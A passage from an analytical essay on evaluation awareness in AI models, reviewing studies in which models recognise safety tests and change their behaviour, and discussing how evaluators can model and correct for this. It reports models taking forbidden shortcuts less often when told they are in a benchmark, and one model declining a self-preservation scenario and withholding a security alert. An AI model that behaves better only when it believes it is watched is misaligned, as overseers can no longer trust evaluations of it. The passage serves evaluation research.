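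AI models can commonly recognise when they are being tested. UK AISI found that every model in its sabotage tests could reliably tell the test scenarios from records of real use when asked to. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the subject of testing unprompted less than Sonnet 4.5 did, although both could tell the difference when asked. Chow (June 2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen within a few months from almost nothing to near the level of American ones. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, attributes the finding to a laboratory called Neo Research and names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

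In *Propensity Inference*, Claude Opus 4.5 voiced at least a suspicion that the situation was artificial in 30% of the transcripts the team checked, ranging from 2% in one environment to 69% in another. The factors under study also changed how often the three Claude 4.5 models were suspicious. A goal conflict or a threat raised the odds by at most about a factor of two, and brief remarks about oversight or success had effects of a similar size, which surprised the team. This weakens one of the advantages described earlier, because an evaluator who changes a single factor in the text and leaves every other word alone may also change the system's belief about being in a test.

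Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model's behaviour look better. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised one scenario as a test of self-preservation, said it wouldn't take part, and so never passed on the security alert. The judge classed this as unsanctioned behaviour. The team considered estimating how awareness affected unsanctioned behaviour in general, but their data gave no strong evidence either way.

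The Mythos 5 investigation separates two beliefs that can bias a test in opposite directions. If a system believes its surroundings are simulated, it may act more recklessly than it would in reality, and the test would overstate the danger. Believing that its alignment is being tested may instead make it behave better than usual, so the test would understate the danger. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of the 100 scenarios that the results of its commands were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their replays of the original incident. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but when asked afterwards, it identified one 45% of the time. The low rate during the task therefore doesn't show that t was low, although the question itself may have prompted the thought.

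The most direct way to measure the effect of t is to change it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, which is about a sevenfold drop in the odds. The previous version, Fable 5.1, took a shortcut in 53% of runs, down only from 57%. The test covered a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

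The result for Fable 5.1 has two explanations, because v and t enter the formula only as a product. Fable 5.1 may have cared little about being in a test (low v), or it may already have been sure that it was in one (high t), so the line added no information. The line may also have worked partly as a hint to behave well. The line can only raise t, but to predict ordinary use, an evaluator needs to know what happens when t falls to zero.

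*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, signs of test awareness inside the network were connected to a concrete choice by the model. For three earlier models the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. The complaint is fair, because an evaluator who knows only that the term v·t is present can't correct for it.

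An internal sign that a model is aware of being tested, a statement of that awareness and an effect on its behaviour also don't have to occur together. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for all three and found that they did not always occur together. They tested causation by steering, which means altering the network's internal activity along a chosen direction. In the open Olmo models, whose developers publish copies from each stage of training, the internal representation of being in a test was present before any fine-tuning. It grew stronger during the first stage of fine-tuning and then stayed stable, but the effects of steering kept growing at every stage. Studies of people also have no equivalent of these published copies, because researchers can't go back and test an adult as a child.

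### Whether to model the decision itself

Järviniemi and colleagues call developing testable theories of AI decision-making a grand challenge for their field, and acknowledge that they haven't met it. Their regression doesn't represent what a system believes about its situation, what it expects its actions to do, or which outcomes it is working towards, and they conclude that their work gives no direct evidence on those questions. In their view, researchers can't even say which factors are strategic without a model of these beliefs, expectations and goals. For instance, private reasoning is an advantage only to a system that expects people to read its reasoning if it isn't private, and cares what they would do next.

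The case for few parameters favours a regression on factors. Kułakowski and colleagues object that nobody can measure Zaller's coefficients independently, and the same is often true of an AI system's beliefs and goals. A regression on factors avoids this problem because the evaluator sets every factor and can check its value. It also attributes no beliefs to the system, so it can't attribute one wrongly.

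But a model of the decision doesn't need more parameters than a regression. With all 12 factors included, the regression in *Propensity Inference* has 41 free effects plus its baselines, while the shortcut model has three latent parameters. The two approaches can also disagree when they have the same number of parameters. Suppose an evaluator varies the size of the harm and the evidence that the victim is real, and the agent has β = 2 and w = 1, with g = 1. The table shows how often the agent takes the shortcut, with the best fit of a regression that adds up separate effects in brackets.

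| | h = 1 | h = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence of a real victim (p = 0.1) | 86% (92%) | 83% (77%) |
| Strong evidence of a real victim (p = 0.9) | 55% (49%) | 17% (23%) |

Each approach has three adjustable numbers for these four rates. The regression has a baseline, an effect of harm and an effect of evidence. The shortcut model has β and one value of w·p for each level of evidence. The shortcut model predicts that doubling the harm will matter much more to an agent that thinks the victim is real, while the regression has to give the doubling the same effect on the log-odds in both rows. About 100 runs of each case would usually be enough to tell which is right. If the regression turned out to be right, that would be evidence against the idea that the agent weighs expected harm.

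Järviniemi and colleagues looked briefly for a pattern of this kind. They tested whether an action's success had more effect on the model's behaviour when someone had given it a goal, as it should for an agent that pursues goals. They found no significant effect. This is only slight evidence against goal-directed explanations, because interactions are hard to measure and the text mentioned success so briefly. The researchers expect interactions to be smaller than the main effects and didn't pursue them further, which may have been a mistake given how much predictable behaviour their regression left unexplained.

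Järviniemi and colleagues propose that language models could work out what a given theory of decision-making predicts in each environment, which would let researchers test theories on far more situations than people could analyse by hand. This would also bring back the danger that Kułakowski and colleagues described, because a fluent model can reconcile almost any theory with almost any transcript by attributing some suitable belief to the system. To guard against this, researchers would have to record the predictions before running the tests and score them on environments that were not used to build the theory. Järviniemi and colleagues also suggest studying more frequent and less serious misbehaviour, which would provide more data on which rival theories make different predictions.

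On balance, Järviniemi and colleagues are right that evaluators need models of decisions, since evaluators cannot distinguish an indifferent system from a mistaken one by listing effects. But the warning about parameters still limits what those models should include. A belief or goal belongs in a model if evaluators can vary it separately from the others and use the model to predict the result in advance. The belief that a victim is real can meet that condition, at least when the system takes in the evidence. Test awareness meets it only partly, because evaluators can announce a test but have no reliable way to convince a system that it isn't in one. Until they do, they should vary v·t over a wide range in the sensitivity sweep.
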